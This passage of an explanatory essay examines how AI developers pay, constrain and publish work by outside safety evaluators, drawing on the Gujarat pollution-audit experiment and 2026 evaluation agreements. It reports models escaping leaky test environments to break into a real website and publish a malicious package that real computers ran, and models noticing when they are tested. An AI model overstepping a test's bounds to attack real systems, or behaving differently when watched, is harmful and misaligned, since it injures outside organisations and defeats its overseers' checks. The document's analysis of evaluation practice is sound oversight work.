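OpenAI's promise that no payment depends on the result removes only part of the conflict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a testing firm hopes to win four more contracts from a developer and would make a profit of $50,000 on each. If a harsh report lowers its chance of getting them by 30 percentage points, the report costs the firm

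0.3 × 4 × $50,000 = $60,000

in expected profit. That is more than it makes on the current contract, even though it collects the current fee whatever it writes.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best experiment on this conflict comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to have outside auditors measure their pollution and report the readings to the state regulator. For two years, about half the plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other half, the researchers and the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff then repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, the assigned auditors also earned more if their readings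 were accurate.

Auditors chosen by the plants reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust). The repeat measurements showed that 59% did, so the auditors missed at least 88% of the plants over the limit. Many of their false readings were just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants polluted less in response.

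Because plants were randomly assigned to the new arrangement, the experiment is strong evidence that the arrangement made auditors more honest. But the arrangement changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the central pool. The fear of a repeat measurement may have mattered just as much.

AI developers and their testers have the same reasons to keep each other happy, but nobody has shown that AI testers falsify results on anything like this scale. Falsification would also be harder to detect. A second inspector can measure the same chimney and compare the two numbers. But if a second red team finds a flaw that the first one missed, the first may have been lazy, unlucky or skilled at finding other kinds of flaws, rather than dishonest.

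A developer can still check part of the work. It can replay the attacks in the team's log to see if they were serious attempts. It can also plant some known flaws in the test copy. If the team finds only two of ten planted flaws, its clean report on everything else is weak evidence that there are no other flaws. This check is rough, because the planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

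Random assignment would need some changes too. Many auditors in Gujarat could do the same job, but few teams can judge whether a model's answers would help somebody build a biological weapon. A central body could draw lots among the qualified teams, but somebody would have to run it and make developers take part, as the regulator did in Gujarat. The government institutes are the nearest equivalent in AI because the public pays their testers, but a developer can still keep them out before a release, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5.1.

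### Who pays outside evaluators now

Developers made several new arrangements with outside evaluators in 2026, most of them after the Hugging Face incident.

| Evaluator and developer | Payment | Time | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research, at OpenAI | METR takes no payment from AI companies | Six days on site | The Hugging Face incident |
| Accenture, at Anthropic | Anthropic pays | Not stated | Training, deployment and safety practices |
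| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Not stated | Six people for four months | Whether models undermine their developer's controls |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | None, but OpenAI covers computing and equipment | Six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| METR, at OpenAI | METR takes no payment from AI companies | Not stated | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitoring |
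| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Not stated | Not stated | Models' internal calculations during training |

Accenture, a consulting firm, is Anthropic's first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies already ran a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that this group encourages companies to adopt Anthropic's tools, and that the press releases about the evaluation did not mention the potential conflict of interest.

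A group of evaluators objected in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. They have a strong case. If a critical report put customers off Anthropic's models, Accenture could lose consulting work worth more than its evaluation fee. Accenture has given the job to Faculty, its specialist AI business, but Faculty's staff still work for Accenture. Some of the letter's signatories may want the work themselves, but that doesn't make their argument wrong.

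Accenture's evaluators are supposed to get employee-like access, which is more than OpenAI has given anybody. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, and few non-profits could supply staff on that scale. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding.

METR, by contrast, takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, apart from free use of the companies' products. But it acknowledges that free computing and its work with unreleased models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship" with the companies. A group that depends on access can lose it after a harsh report, just as a paid firm can lose its next contract. Tom's Guide reports that METR reviewed Claude Opus 5.5 without pay, and that Anthropic had a chance to edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

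### The case for paying testers

Refusing payment also has drawbacks, because unpaid testing excludes people who can't afford to work for nothing, such as a freelance security researcher or a nurse who could judge medical answers. It favours people with salaries from elsewhere and groups with generous donors, who may have their own interests. A developer that relies on unpaid testers draws on a narrower range of experience.

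OpenAI similarly says it offers to pay all its outside assessors because it wants the field to have stable funding. It pays in money or by covering the cost of using its models.

Evaluators can also be short-staffed. Two people from METR and one from another non-profit investigated the Hugging Face incident inside OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, though they acknowledged in their report that such agents have much worse judgment than human researchers. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. More staff and more time would have helped. OpenAI at first gave them only two days on site, though it later invited them back twice. The article discloses that Mother Jones' parent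 company has sued OpenAI, so the magazine is not a neutral observer.

The testers' financial independence from the developer matters most. A firm with 50 customers can survive losing one that is unhappy with a report, but a firm that gets 80% of its income from a single developer probably can't. Before hiring a team, a developer could ask what share of the team's income it would provide. It could also pay for several tests in advance and give up the right to cancel the later ones because it dislikes the first report. A neutral body, such as a university, could choose the team and hold the money. This would copy part of the Gujarat arrangement without waiting for a regulator.

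### What testers may publish

OpenAI has published extracts from its agreements with outside assessors. One agreement classifies its own terms and the testers' work as OpenAI's confidential information. The testers can use their work for research and academic publication, but not commercially, and only after OpenAI has approved the text in writing. Output from unreleased models, including "versions and snapshots", is also confidential, so results from an early version might stay confidential after the finished model is released.

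Another extract has looser terms. Most information stops being confidential two years after OpenAI discloses it, unless it is a trade secret, and researchers don't need approval for non-commercial publications about the publicly released version. OpenAI describes the extracts as illustrative, so individual testers may have different terms.

OpenAI can reasonably check reports for confidentiality and accuracy, because a tester might accidentally reveal a working attack or misunderstand how the product works. But the extracts set no deadline for approval, so OpenAI could delay a report for weeks without formally refusing it. In September 2026, the company published seven principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they include giving the developer time to fix findings before publication. This is also reasonable if the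 time is limited.

The agreements OpenAI made in November allow more openness. Apollo will publish two reports, and the blogger Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) gives its terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain its working conditions "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the agreement.

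The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* are similar. Transluce controls the text of its report, subject to redactions, and will disclose what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

However, Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, because the Hugging Face incident happened during internal testing. If Transluce found a similar danger in an internal model, the board committee would receive the full findings, but the public would not.

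### How much embedded evaluators can see

Apollo argues for embedded evaluation in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders have usually tested models shortly before release, and Apollo thinks such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst accidents could happen while a company uses a model internally. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Models may also notice they are being tested, as Astra often did. Apollo sells its expertise to developers and would benefit from more of this work, but its argument fits what happened at OpenAI.

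OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but the November agreements provide less. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest others. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told the same reporters that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages.

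Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. These limits matter because employees often know about undocumented problems.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. Such rules are especially useful for embedded evaluators, who may become friends with the people they assess or hope to work for them.

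Mowshowitz welcomes the four agreements but thinks they fall short of Altman's promise. He particularly doubts Goodfire's role, which he compares to contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Such work may be very useful to OpenAI, but the public should not treat it as an independent check.

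The other agreements are still a big improvement on earlier practice. Apollo had three days to test Astra before its release, and now has six people inside the company for four months. METR will set its own priorities within the training run it examines. But according to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed in October.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

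Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. At least two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing OpenAI's intellectual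 property. Wang said staff would now conclude that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups.

OpenAI's account is very different. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders said an investigation had found that all three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and had uncovered a breach of trust beyond what the three described in their public letter. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, and said OpenAI was still committed to embedding outside assessors. OpenAI announced the four agreements about five weeks later.

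Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI has not published its evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep an employment dispute private. An employee can raise legitimate concerns and also break a confidentiality rule, and the public statements don't settle whether that happened here.

The dismissals could make outside testing harder in either case. Employees who don't know what they may share will probably tell testers less than they are allowed to. A developer can reduce this problem by putting in writing what its staff may share with a particular team and whom to ask when they are unsure. It should also promise not to punish them for answering the team's questions honestly within those rules. Otherwise, employees may be afraid to talk to testers even if the contract gives testers the right to interview them.

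### When the test itself does harm

Outside testing can also cause damage. In 2026, test environments supplied by the AI testing firm Irregular let models from several developers reach real organisations. A column in SC Media describes what went wrong.

In OpenAI's case, a test environment that was supposed to be isolated could reach the public internet, although the test instructions said the model had no internet access. The exercise's invented name for its target happened to match a real domain. The model broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise.

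Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 hacking tests and found three in which its models had reached real systems from an outside supplier's test environment. In one test, a model published a malicious software package to a public registry, and real computers downloaded and ran it. Two of the affected organisations Anthropic could contact had not noticed anything until it told them. According to Tom's Guide, METR was investigating the incidents in early October.

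Irregular said that its customers' disclosures all traced back to the same issue in one test scenario. It fixed the issue and notified those affected. It has since described further work on documenting how it sets up tests, sharing forensic evidence and rechecking its environments. This was a good response, but the case shows a danger of relying on a few specialist suppliers, because one mistake can affect every developer that uses the same scenario.

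The Hugging Face attack began in OpenAI's own test environment, so keeping the tests in-house would not have made them safe. A developer has to check the test environment no matter who runs it.

Complete records are important because these failures are rare. Three cases in 141,000 runs is one in 47,000. If Anthropic had reviewed only 1,000 runs picked at random, its chance of seeing at least one of the three would have been about

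1 − (1 − 1/47,000)^1,000 ≈ 2%.

SC Media's columnist proposes that evaluators keep a dated record of every run, including the version of the environment, its network rules, its targets, and the settings of the model and its safeguards. Evaluators would also have to tell a customer about any serious defect they later found in an environment used in that customer's tests, even if they found it during someone else's test. On request, they would check which of the customer's past runs the defect had affected.

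The last of these duties is hard to fulfil afterwards, because logs expire and staff change settings without recording them. The testing firm should therefore build record-keeping into its system before the work starts. This will raise the price somewhat, but without it the customer may be unable to find out whether its model attacked someone outside the test, which is a much bigger problem than the added expense.

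### Terms to put in the contract

Developers probably restrict time more often than any other contract term. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed to test Astra in five business days, narrowed its work to fit, and then got only four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

The curve that Maillart and colleagues fitted to software bounties gives a rough idea of what the testers lose. If total findings grow as t^0.6, four days of testing produce

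(4 ÷ 20)^0.6 ≈ 38%

of what 20 days would. If the testers spend the first three days getting the system to work, they have one day left instead of 17, and the figure falls to

(1 ÷ 17)^0.6 ≈ 18%.

Red-teaming may not follow this curve, but any test takes time to set up. The contract should start counting days when the testers' access works, and add a day for each day they lose to a fault on the developer's side.

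The developer has to set most of the scope, since it knows what it plans to release. But it should not dictate the testers' methods, or it may lose the kind of second opinion that AISI's test of Astra provided. It could also leave perhaps a fifth of the testing time free for leads outside the agreed scope.

Retesting is easy to forget because the developer already has the report by then. Suppose the testers find ten flaws and each repair has an 80% chance of working. The chance that all ten work is

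0.8^10 ≈ 11%.

The developer's staff can replay the original attacks, but a repair may stop one attack and still allow a slightly different one. The people who found the flaw are well placed to look for these variations, so the developer should reserve a few of their days for after the repairs are ready.

| Term | What to agree in writing |
|---|---|
| Scope | The exact version, features and harms, with some time for other leads |
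| Access | What the testers get, who can refuse them more, and a list of refusals |
| Time | Working days, counted from when access works |
| Method | The testers choose their attacks and explain how they graded the results |
| Isolation | Both sides check network limits and target names before testing, and either can stop a run |
| Logs | A dated record of every run and its settings |
| Later errors | Prompt notice of serious defects, with a list of the affected runs |
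| Retesting | Time for the same team to attack the repairs |
| Publication | The right to publish findings and limits after a fixed delay, with redactions only for stated reasons |

The developer and the testers are most likely to disagree about publication. The EU Code's limit of 30 business days for evaluations after release is a reasonable starting point. A developer that needs longer to fix a dangerous flaw could ask a neutral expert to approve an extension. In the meantime, the testers could publish how severe the flaw is and that it remains unfixed, without describing the attack.

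Some developers don't need the results published. The bank from the earlier example may only want to know how to protect its payment system, and a private report is enough for that. But the bank should not then advertise that independent experts have tested its app, because customers could not find out what the experts tested or found.
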